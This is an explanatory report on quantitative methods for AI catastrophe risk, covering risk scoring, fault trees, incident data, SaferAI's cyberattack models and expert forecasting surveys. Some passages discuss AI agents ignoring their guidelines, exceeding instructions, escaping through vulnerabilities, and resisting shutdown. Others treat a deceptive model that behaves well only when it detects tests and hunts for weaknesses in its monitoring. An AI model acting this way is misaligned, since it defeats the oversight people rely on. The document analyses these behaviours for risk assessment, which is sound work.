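| Final hazard | It infiltrates the controls of a power grid |
| Who is harmed | People who depend on the grid, through a long blackout |

The team begins with severity. In the framework's examples for reasoning, a massive attack on critical infrastructure is at level 3, which starts at 700 deaths.

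For likelihood, the team breaks the pathway into steps. In one test, experts got the agent to ignore its guidelines in 30% of attempts. The team puts the chance that the agent then reaches a grid's controls at 1%, and the chance that the resulting blackout kills at least 700 people at 5%:

0.30 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00015

But 30% is the rate for one attempt, and the assessment covers five years. After ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 97%, so the probability of the first step should be close to 1. The corrected result is about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The original and corrected results are both in likelihood level 5, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so the mistake doesn't affect the score. Severity 3 and likelihood 5 give a risk level of 4.

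A second assessor thinks many grids have poor security and puts the middle step at 10%. The likelihood rises to 1 in 200, which is level 6, and the risk level becomes 5. The two assessors compare their evidence. If neither persuades the other and both have good reasons, the team records a 5.

The report card shows only the highest risk level for each group. If another reasoning scenario scores 6, the card shows a 6 for reasoning and the blackout doesn't appear there. The output log still lists the blackout and the assumptions behind it, and a grid of all the scenarios includes it in the count. The card also sorts risks by the part of society they threaten, such as critical infrastructure or public health.

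Broad bands help people who disagree to reach a shared score, but they hide large differences in risk at the top of the scale. The framework's examples put an AI system that disempowers humanity at severity level 6. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% by 2070 would give a risk level of 9, the maximum, as would any figure from 1% to 40%. A safety measure that cut the probability from 40% to 2% would therefore leave the risk level unchanged.

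The tables also need proofreading. Hurricane Katrina appears as an example of severity level 3, although it did over $100 billion in damage and level 4 starts at $40 billion. Level 5 includes 15,000 job losses, but level 4 requires 12 million. No likelihood level covers a 1 in 1 billion chance, because the second-lowest level stops at 1 in 100 million and the lowest starts at 1 in 1 trillion.

### Little testing so far

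There is little evidence that the framework works. Wisakanto and colleagues had experts from high-risk industries review it. The experts liked how it breaks up scenarios and records uncertainty, and recommended exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. This feedback is useful for the design, but it doesn't show whether the scores are accurate, or even whether two teams would score the same system similarly. In a table comparing methods, Wisakanto and colleagues rate PRA "high" on most criteria but "low" on enforcing objectivity.

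The spreadsheet is an early version from November 2024. PRA for AI lists planned additions, including a detailed assessment of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt for many uses. Several teams could assess the same model separately and publish their logs, which would test the consistency of the assessments without waiting for a catastrophe.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also traces pathways but leaves out the probabilities. Chin describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence, and maps the steps between them in a flowchart. For biological weapons, for example, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. This method takes much less work than a full PRA for AI assessment and could help a developer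 find where to intervene, but it can't show which of two pathways deserves more money.

Chin's most helpful contribution here is to separate the risks of sudden and gradual loss of control. A fault tree needs a definite event at the top. An AI system escaping from a company's servers is such an event, but if people hand decisions over to AI one by one for twenty years, there may be no day on which they lose control. For risks that arise from feedback and interaction, Chin recommends methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for ways control over a system can become inadequate even if no part of it breaks.

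### When the component fights back

Even for a sudden event, the failures in a fault tree may not be independent. Two pumps can also share a cause of failure, but an AI system trying to escape could deliberately search for a single weakness common to its tests, monitoring and shutdown procedure, and wait to act until it had found one.

An analyst can partly allow for this by splitting the tree at the top, according to whether the system is working against its safeguards. Suppose there are three safeguards, which fail independently within each branch. If the system is cooperative, each fails 1 time in 100, so all three fail together one time in a million. If it is hostile and capable, each fails half the time, so all three fail one time in eight. With a 1% chance that the system is hostile, the overall risk is about 1 in 800, and nearly all of it comes from the hostile branch. The result depends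 on the 1%, and there are no failure records from which to estimate it.

Testing may not supply the number either. Suppose an assessor starts 90% confident that a model is honest and splits the other 10% equally between a deceptive model that can't recognise a test and one that can. The honest model passes every test, the first deceptive model passes half of them, and the second passes them all because it behaves well whenever it detects a test. Ten passes practically rule out the first deceptive model. But they raise the probability of the second from 5% to 5.3%, and a thousand more passes would leave it there. To lower it, the assessor would need another kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings or monitoring that the model can't detect.

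Other diagrams solve some of these problems. A Bayesian network, which links events by how the probability of each depends on the others, can represent shared causes directly. But Jackson and colleagues note that a standard network can't contain loops, so it has trouble representing a safeguard and an attacker's behaviour that each change in response to the other. The number of probabilities it needs can also grow exponentially with the number of causes, so an event with ten yes-or-no causes may require 1,024. Specialists have not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, and two groups that modelled the same risk in different ways would find it hard to compare their results.

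Fault trees work best for systems made of distinct components. An engineer can estimate how often an access control is set up wrongly, a log fails to record or an emergency shutdown doesn't work, because companies have long experience with such failures. The tree can then show which of these failures would matter if an AI system misbehaved. It is much less suited to estimating how often or how cleverly the system will misbehave.

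### What near misses could supply

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its AI agents acted outside their instructions. None became a catastrophe, but a record of such incidents could help fill in the early branches of an event tree. The tree might branch on whether an agent exceeds its instructions, whether it gets past a technical barrier, whether staff are slow to notice, whether it resists being shut down, and whether serious harm follows.

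Suppose a company discloses 20 incidents. In 8 of them the agent got past a barrier, and in 2 of those 8 nobody noticed for more than a day. Neither of those 2 agents resisted shutdown. An analyst could estimate the second branch at 8 in 20, or 40%, and the third at 2 in 8, or 25%. The fourth has no failures in two trials. The formula for clean records gives an upper limit of 78% at 95% confidence, so the data provide almost no information about whether an agent would resist.

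Even the early estimates could be far off, because the sample isn't random. Staff can report only what they notice, so any breach that the monitoring misses completely is left out of the data, which makes the monitoring look better than it is. If another 8 agents had got past a barrier and nobody ever found out, the share of breaches that went unnoticed for more than a day would be 10 in 16, or 63%, instead of 25%.

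A company's choice of which incidents to publish can distort the figures in the other direction. If it disclosed the 20 most striking incidents and left out 200 trivial ones in which the agent met no barrier or stopped at one, counting the omitted incidents would lower the share that got past a barrier from 40% to under 4%. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also noted that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage, so checking a risk model against past incidents is difficult even when records exist.

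The first branch needs a count of all the occasions on which an agent could have gone wrong. Twenty incidents in a million tasks is a rate 1,000 times higher than twenty in a billion. Without this denominator, nobody can tell whether agents are becoming safer. If incidents double in a year while the number of tasks quadruples, the rate has halved. The NRC can divide incidents by reactor-years because it knows how many reactors are running. The closest equivalent for AI would be hours of agent activity, counted separately for agents that can only read files and agents that can run code or spend money. An hour of deliberate testing with safeguards switched off should not count the same as an hour of ordinary use.

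Near misses involving AI also go out of date quickly, so investigators should record what stopped each one. A barrier that kept an agent from escaping may hold next time, but if the agent failed for lack of skill, the incident offers little reassurance because a more skilled successor may arrive within months. An incident scheme like the one Britain has promised to consider would be much more useful if it required this information and the hours of activity.

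Wisakanto and colleagues propose a shared database of complete and partial pathways, and suggest checking risk estimates against past events where possible. Near misses would allow a more direct check. Before a company releases a new agent, assessors could write down how often they expect it to exceed its instructions and how often they expect it to get past a barrier when it does. Six months later, they could compare those predictions with the logs. If they were wrong by a factor of ten about events that happen every month, there would be little reason to trust their estimates for the last branch of the tree.

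## A quantitative model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Victims, insurers and police record some of the damage from cyberattacks. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, used such records in one of the first systematic attempts to quantify harm from AI misuse. Its paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine models of cyberattacks, each of which produces an expected yearly loss in dollars.

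### Four numbers multiplied

Every model has the same form:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups make 2 attempts each in a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage:

100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million

Now suppose AI draws in 50 more groups, lets each group make 4 attempts, and raises the success rate to 8%:

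150 × 4 × 0.08 × $1 million = $48 million

The three changes multiply, so the loss is 4.8 times as large (1.5 × 2 × 1.6), even though no factor more than doubled. A study that measured only how much AI improves a single attack would find the factor of 1.6 and miss the threefold rise in the number of attacks.

Murray and colleagues divide the increase among its causes using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In this example, the extra attempts account for 44% of the increase, the higher success rate for 30% and the new groups for 26%.

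### Nine kinds of attack

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, combines lists of attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 possibilities. The team kept plausible combinations that seemed likely to benefit from AI, mostly ones that had happened before, and removed near-duplicates. The last column below gives the direction of change in estimated loss when attackers had the best AI of late 2025.

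| Scenario | Attacker | Change with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | Lone amateur | Up, the largest rise |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three criminals | Up |
| Theft and sale of login details | One to three criminals | Up |
| Knocking online services offline | Criminal syndicate | Up |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | Syndicate of about ten | Up |
| Ransomware against large firms | Syndicate of about ten | Down |
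| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Leading state hackers | Up |
| Sabotage of a major electricity company | Leading state hackers | Up |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top state unit | Down |

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours familiar attacks. They think this is justified over the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total. That is reasonable for a company setting next year's security budget, but the bias is a bigger weakness for a government worried about catastrophe, since the worst event may well be unfamiliar.

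### A year without AI

The published example is ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals copy a company's files, lock the originals and demand payment. The team first estimated the losses if AI gave attackers no significant help.

The model started with about 700 partners of the gangs that supply ransomware, and assumed that 200 of these were groups of roughly ten people. It then kept only the share that attack firms of the size in the scenario, in the way the scenario describes. That left about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

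The team made three rough estimates of how many attacks each group attempts per year. It got 150 from the hours available to ten people, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep a group together, and it settled on 200. An attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps, each with an estimated 50% to 90% chance of success, and multiplying these gives an overall chance of 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million on average, mostly for recovery rather than ransom.

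10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team compared this estimate with what criminals earn. If everyone in the trade made as much per person as these ten groups, total ransom income would be about $600 million a year, and recorded payments worldwide were $813 million in 2024. The match is encouraging, but it tests only the product of factors such as the number of attempts and the success rate. Twice as many attempts with half the success rate would fit the record equally well.

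The number of attempted attacks is especially hard to estimate because failed attacks leave few public traces and sources count different things. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would be about 160,000 per criminal based on the team's own estimate of the number of criminals.

An outside specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is good evidence that the expert read carefully, though an expert can notice that a probability is far off without knowing its correct value.

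### Adding an imaginary AI

To estimate uplift, the team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. Cybench contains puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. An expert reads one task and imagines an AI that can reliably solve it and any easier task, but usually fails at harder ones. The expert then estimates, for example, how many attempts a group would make if it had that AI. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them.

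The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They made estimates separately, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them. Each person had to make 50 estimates to cover ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, so the human experts assessed only the scenario about smaller firms.

For all nine scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates in the role of five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert reviewed the estimates for implausible values. All the changes in the table above come from these estimates.

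The human experts' and the model's probability estimates were close in the one scenario they shared, differing by at most 6% on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers differed much more, with the model's up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large for the human experts as for the model.

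Neither group was fully consistent. The model sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve all the easier ones. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

### From guesses to a distribution of losses

Multiplying the experts' best guesses into a single number would hide all this uncertainty, so the team used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer fits a probability distribution to each expert's range for each quantity. Then, 100,000 times, it picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Three draws for the invented example might look like this.

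| Groups | Attempts each | Success rate | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 6% | $0.5 million | $11 million |
| 150 | 4 | 8% | $1 million | $48 million |
| 250 | 6 | 12% | $3 million | $540 million |

The middle of the three results is $48 million, but the mean is about $200 million because everything is high in one draw, which raises the average. A government that budgeted for the middle result would set aside far too little on average.

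Drawing all the values from one expert at a time also affects the result. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave three factors unchanged and another thinks it will triple each of them. Keeping each expert's answers together gives a combined multiplier of either 1 or 27, which averages 14. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 8, because all three factors triple together less often.

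For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulation with model-generated estimates gave these yearly losses.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times its bottom, and the top of the second is nearly 100 times its bottom. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the model gives only weak evidence about how much worse the stronger AI would be. The $103 million figure is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, because it is the peak of a simulated distribution while the baseline is a product of best guesses. Their similarity therefore does not show that AI made no difference.

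These ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so a bad year could exceed them. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates the total where rare, enormous losses make up much of the risk, and recommend modelling those losses separately. The losses in the table are totals over many attacks, about 130 a year in the baseline, so a total above $1 billion would not mean that any one attack was a catastrophe.

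### Why two of the estimates fell

It would be surprising if AI made the best state hackers less dangerous. In explaining its estimates, the AI model suggested that unreliable tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues found a second cause in the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, the average of the fitted curve is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

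Suppose the baseline for some quantity ranges from 0 to 100, with a most likely value of 10 and an average of 23. If the model raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to 5–25, the average falls to 13. The estimated risk falls by 44% even though the best guess rises by a fifth. The model often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way, so part of the reported fall comes from how it expressed uncertainty.

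The same effect could be hiding some of the increase in the other seven scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions but think the comparisons and directions can help set priorities. The two falls are a reason to be cautious about the directions too. It is safer to conclude that none of the four factors dominated across the scenarios, so a defence that only makes individual attacks harder would leave the other factors unaddressed.

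### From a puzzle score to a probability

The model's weakest step is the one from a benchmark score to a real attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied this step alone in an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy working malware against a large company, and told them that the chance without AI was 25%.

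The experts saw five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if their AI could solve that task but nothing harder. They estimated 30–35% for the AI of early 2025 and 40–65% for AI that could solve the whole benchmark.

Those figures come from only five experts. Seven finished, but the team excluded two for misunderstanding the question. The other five had worked in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions. For the fourth task, three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, and two in the other gave 33%.

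The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solved such hard problems would help them greatly. The second replied that a competition puzzle is a tidy, isolated problem, whereas a real operation involves many messy ones at once. Both groups were interpreting the same score, and Murray and colleagues recognise that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI.

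The disagreement compounds when an attack has more steps. An estimate of 60% is 1.8 times an estimate of 33%, and if the two groups differed by that ratio on five steps, their expected losses would differ about twentyfold. The errors would not cancel, because the same doubt about whether puzzles predict real ability affects every step.

Some links in the full model are even weaker. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the team tied the chance that a victim pays a ransom to Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well criminals could encrypt the files. Estimating an AI's current level also takes some improvisation. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks scattered through the difficulty ranking, so the team added up their ranks and treated the system as if it had solved the 14 easiest tasks.

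### When the benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best AIs score close to the maximum. It can no longer distinguish an AI that barely solves the hardest task from one that could do far more, so the risk model would assign both the same risk. The team therefore chose benchmarks on which the best AIs still scored well below the maximum. In October 2025, the best scores it used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

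If AI keeps improving at the pace METR has measured, that room will soon run out. The row for AI that solves both benchmarks described future systems in 2025, but it is probably the better guide to late 2026. A September 2026 survey of AI risk models by Jackson and colleagues still described the method with the same two benchmarks. To keep the model useful, its builders would have to find harder tests and repeat the expert estimates for each one.

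### What changed in 2026

The model assumes that attackers have full use of an AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not respond. Murray and colleagues defend the first assumption on the grounds that people can still get around the safeguards on leading models. They defend the second by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

Safeguards could lower the expected loss considerably. If attackers had only a 50% chance of getting unrestricted access to the AI in the first example, the expected loss would be $29 million, halfway between $10 million without the AI and $48 million with it. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for this probability in future. It should apply only to the extra loss, because criminals who can't use the AI will carry on without it. The size of this factor now matters in practice, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5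 for general use with additional safeguards, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

Clyde & Co warned in June 2026 that AI may shorten the time needed to find and exploit weaknesses, while many organisations still have old systems and a backlog of repairs. This warning supports the assumption that defenders will lag, but it is not a measurement.

The effect of faster attacks depends on how quickly a company installs patches, the updates that repair known flaws. British agencies reported in 2023 that criminals often had a working attack within a week of a patch's release, and that 10% of devices might still lack the patch after four months. If AI cut the criminals' time from a week to one day, a firm that patches after 120 days would be exposed for 119 days instead of 113, an increase of about 5%. A firm that patches after 10 days would be exposed for 9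 days instead of 3, which is three times as long. A model based on slow firms would therefore underestimate how much faster attacks increase the exposure of firms that patch quickly.

Some of the model-generated reasoning is also out of date. For the attack on a major electricity company, the simulated experts consistently stated that late-2025 AI could not give meaningful help with sophisticated attacks. The 2026 test in which an AI agent escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability is a good reason to redo the estimate, although it is weak evidence of how often criminals succeed.

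In an analysis reported by Insurance Times (2026) in April, CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, found that insurers treat AI as a multiplier of existing threats, much as SaferAI does. CyberCube also warned that many insured companies depend on the same few providers. Better estimates of the four factors would not account for this shared dependence.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The expected annual loss is $10 million. If the companies fail independently, the total loss will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If they all depend on one provider that has a 1% chance per year of failing, the expected loss is still $10 million, but about once in 100 years the actual loss will be $1 billion. SaferAI's formula gives the same answer in both cases. The difference matters to an insurer, and to a government that wants to know the chance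 of a national emergency.

### Where a loss record helps

The new cyber entries in the UK register place each risk in a broad band, and an official could defend the same band for years. A forecast of losses in dollars is easier to prove wrong than a band. If a model predicts that AI will multiply losses by ten and yearly losses stay flat, Murray and colleagues would count that as strong evidence against it.

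Smaller effects are harder to test. Worldwide ransom payments fell by about 36% between 2023 and 2024, while AI was improving rapidly. Police operations, victims' willingness to pay and the choice of targets all affect the total, so ordinary variation could easily hide a one-third increase due to AI. Analysts would need several years of data, or separate records for attacks with and without AI.

Even so, cybercrime suits this kind of model much better than an unprecedented event does. Ransomware happens often enough for an analyst to estimate a baseline, check it against criminals' income and discover within a few years that a forecast was badly wrong. The method works by multiplying a baseline, and an attack that has never happened has a baseline of zero attackers and zero attempts, so the analyst has to invent a starting figure. Biological attacks are rare enough to pose a similar problem,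 and loss of control has no baseline at all.

The same weakness appears within SaferAI's nine scenarios. The estimates for ransomware and for sabotage of electricity networks have the same format and come from the same five invented experts, but the sabotage estimates have much less history behind them. Thousands of companies have suffered ransomware attacks, while very few electricity networks have been successfully sabotaged. Confidence should therefore be lowest for the power-grid scenarios, which are also the closest to a catastrophe.

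## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

Unlike ransomware, AI catastrophe has no record of past losses, so researchers who want a probability have to ask people to estimate one. In 2022, a group of forecasters with outstanding track records put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.01%. In late 2025, a panel of AI risk specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, about 2,000 times as high. The two groups probably disagreed about AI, but they also answered different questions, and the researchers combined their answers in different ways.

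### Estimates in rounds

In the Delphi method, which Swiss officials used for their national risk analysis, experts revise their estimates separately over several rounds and see one another's reasons without names. They can disagree with a well-known expert without having to do so in person, and those who misread the question have a chance to notice.

Experts may also move their estimates towards the group's just because they were outliers. Suppose four experts say 1%, 2%, 3% and 30%, and the last one drops to 5% after seeing the other answers. This improves the panel's forecast if someone found a mistake in that expert's reasoning, but if the expert merely felt exposed, the panel has lost its only warning. The final numbers are the same in both cases, so readers also need the experts' written reasons to tell which happened.

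Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US experts to judge 11 kinds of law and policy over three rounds. By the end, the experts were more sceptical that most of these measures were feasible. The study can't show whether their later view was more accurate.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. The experts answer test questions from their own field, to which only the organisers know the answers. For each quantity, they give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being too low. If an expert judges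 uncertainty well, then out of 20 true answers, about one should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

| Where the true answer fell | Ideal expert | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between middle and high | 9 | 10 | 5 |
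| Above the high value | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Expert B is overconfident, because half the answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Cooke measures the mismatch with

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in each row and pᵢ is the ideal share. The result is 0.22 for A and 20.4 for B. An ideal expert would do at least as badly as A 97% of the time through luck alone, but as badly as B only about once in 7,000. These probabilities, 0.97 and 0.00014, are the experts' calibration scores.

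Cooke then multiplies each calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if B's information score is 2.5 times A's, B gets less than a thousandth of A's weight. If A puts the chance of an accident at 2% and B puts it at 20%, the plain average is 11%, but the average using Cooke's weights is about 2%.

The method depends on test questions that resemble the real one. Organisers can test an expert on pumps with questions about other pumps. For AI catastrophe, they could ask about benchmark scores or cybercrime losses, but an expert who predicts those well may have no insight into whether people would lose control of an AI system. None of the AI surveys described below weights its headline figures this way.

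### One panel, three answers

Most surveys give every expert equal weight, but the organisers still have to choose a rule for combining the answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 10.5% and the median, the middle answer, is 2%. A third rule uses odds, o = p / (1 − p), and takes their geometric mean:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5) = 0.024

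Converted back, this is a probability of 2.3%. The rules also react differently when one expert has a change of mind.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest rises from 40% to 80% | Lowest falls from 0.1% to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5% | 18.5% | 10.5% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 3.3% | 0.6% |

There is a good argument for each rule. The mean is correct if exactly one of the five experts has the right model of AI and each is equally likely to be that expert. The median limits the effect of a careless or extreme answer. The geometric mean of odds treats new evidence consistently, so if a discovery doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds also double. But under this rule, a single answer of 0% makes the pooled result 0%.

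The hypothetical pause in AI development discussed earlier broke even at a 5% chance of catastrophe. After consulting the same five people, a government that used the mean would pause, while one that used either of the other rules would not.

The method used to combine estimates makes little difference when forecasters agree. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) had six estimates, ranging from 10% to 30%, of the probability of a major natural pandemic within ten years. Their geometric mean was 22%, and their ordinary mean is 23%. Experts disagree far more about AI catastrophe, so survey organizers should publish results using several methods.

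### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent Delphi study of AI risks, conducted by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. They estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no additional measures against AI risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

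| Risk | Experts in that field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With "pragmatic" measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, was not among the top five for average severity. But the experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%, falling to 9% with pragmatic measures. Saeri and colleagues described these measures only as cost-effective efforts to address AI risks, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

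In the survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy", or similar damage in any of seven other areas. One kind of harm was enough, because experts were to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, which publishes the survey's wording. For infrastructure, the example was several countries without power. Read literally, that would include the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which ended within a day for most people.

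The death threshold is also much higher than the financial one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage. At that rate, a million deaths equal $2.2 trillion, which is 22 times the financial threshold.

The question also left unclear whether each level of harm "over the next 5 years" had to come from one event. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. At that rate, losses would total nearly $105 billion over five years. Only part of that crime involves AI, but an expert who expected AI to increase fraud worldwide could reach the threshold by adding up many small losses.

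The answer format may have raised the estimates too. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they are given. Someone with no opinion who divided the points equally would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest figures in the table. This doesn't prove that the experts spread their points too evenly, but researchers could test for the effect by giving another group more levels below catastrophe and checking whether the estimates for catastrophe fell.

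### Who answered, and what the average hides

Saeri and colleagues sent invitations to 826 people they could track, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Most of the other participants came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

An invented example shows how much a 20% response rate could matter. Suppose a fifth of the people invited are worried and would say 30%, while everyone else would say 2%. The mean for the whole group is 7.6%. If 40% of the worried people reply and only 15% of the others do, the overall response rate is 20%, but the mean among those who reply is 13.2%. The median is 2% in both cases.

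Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned. Experts also rated only risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. People may choose a field because they think it is dangerous. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came 8th, although specialists had ranked it 20th for severity.

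The headline figures are means, and Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave sharply different probabilities of catastrophe. A mean can therefore exceed 10% even if most experts gave a lower figure. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects uncertainty about the panel's average, not about whether the panel is right. The data are public, so anyone can compare the medians.

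Readers also cannot combine the 18 risks into an overall probability by treating them as independent, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability, and one disaster could belong to several more categories. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability and warn against inferring a high one.

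### From the paper to the press

The University of Queensland's press release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophe* (2026) kept the choice between deaths, money and damage to society. But its list of top priorities included governance failure and left out power centralisation and false information, which are both in the paper's top five.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* strayed further from the paper. It opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions", although the experts could have been thinking of financial losses. The article gave the full definition lower down. It also presented the five most severe risks as the five most likely to be catastrophic, but misalignment, which was not among them, had a higher chance of catastrophe than false information. It said the chances stayed above 10% with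 mitigations, but only three of the five did.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* followed the paper more closely and gave all three parts of the definition near the top. An official who read only a headline could easily mistake a 10% chance of a broad set of harms for a 10% chance of a million deaths.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Most superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting contest run by a US intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

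Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes for good arguments. Hadshar and the institute summarised the results, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The median forecasts for AI are below.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
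| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

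The teams disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any practical way to kill everyone. Sceptics cited the logistics and the millions of people who live in remote places. Others replied that people would give AI control of critical systems because doing so was efficient, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

A follow-up survey helps to separate these disputes. Among its respondents, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, a ninefold gap. When the institute told them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. The medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7% on the same assumption. Much of the gap may therefore have been about timing, though the follow-up defined extinction less precisely.

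Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward the forecaster for accuracy, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other forecasters would say. Those who predicted others best tended to give lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them had discussed forecasts together for years. A high score may therefore reflect how well a person knows the group, and it can't reveal an error that the whole group shares.

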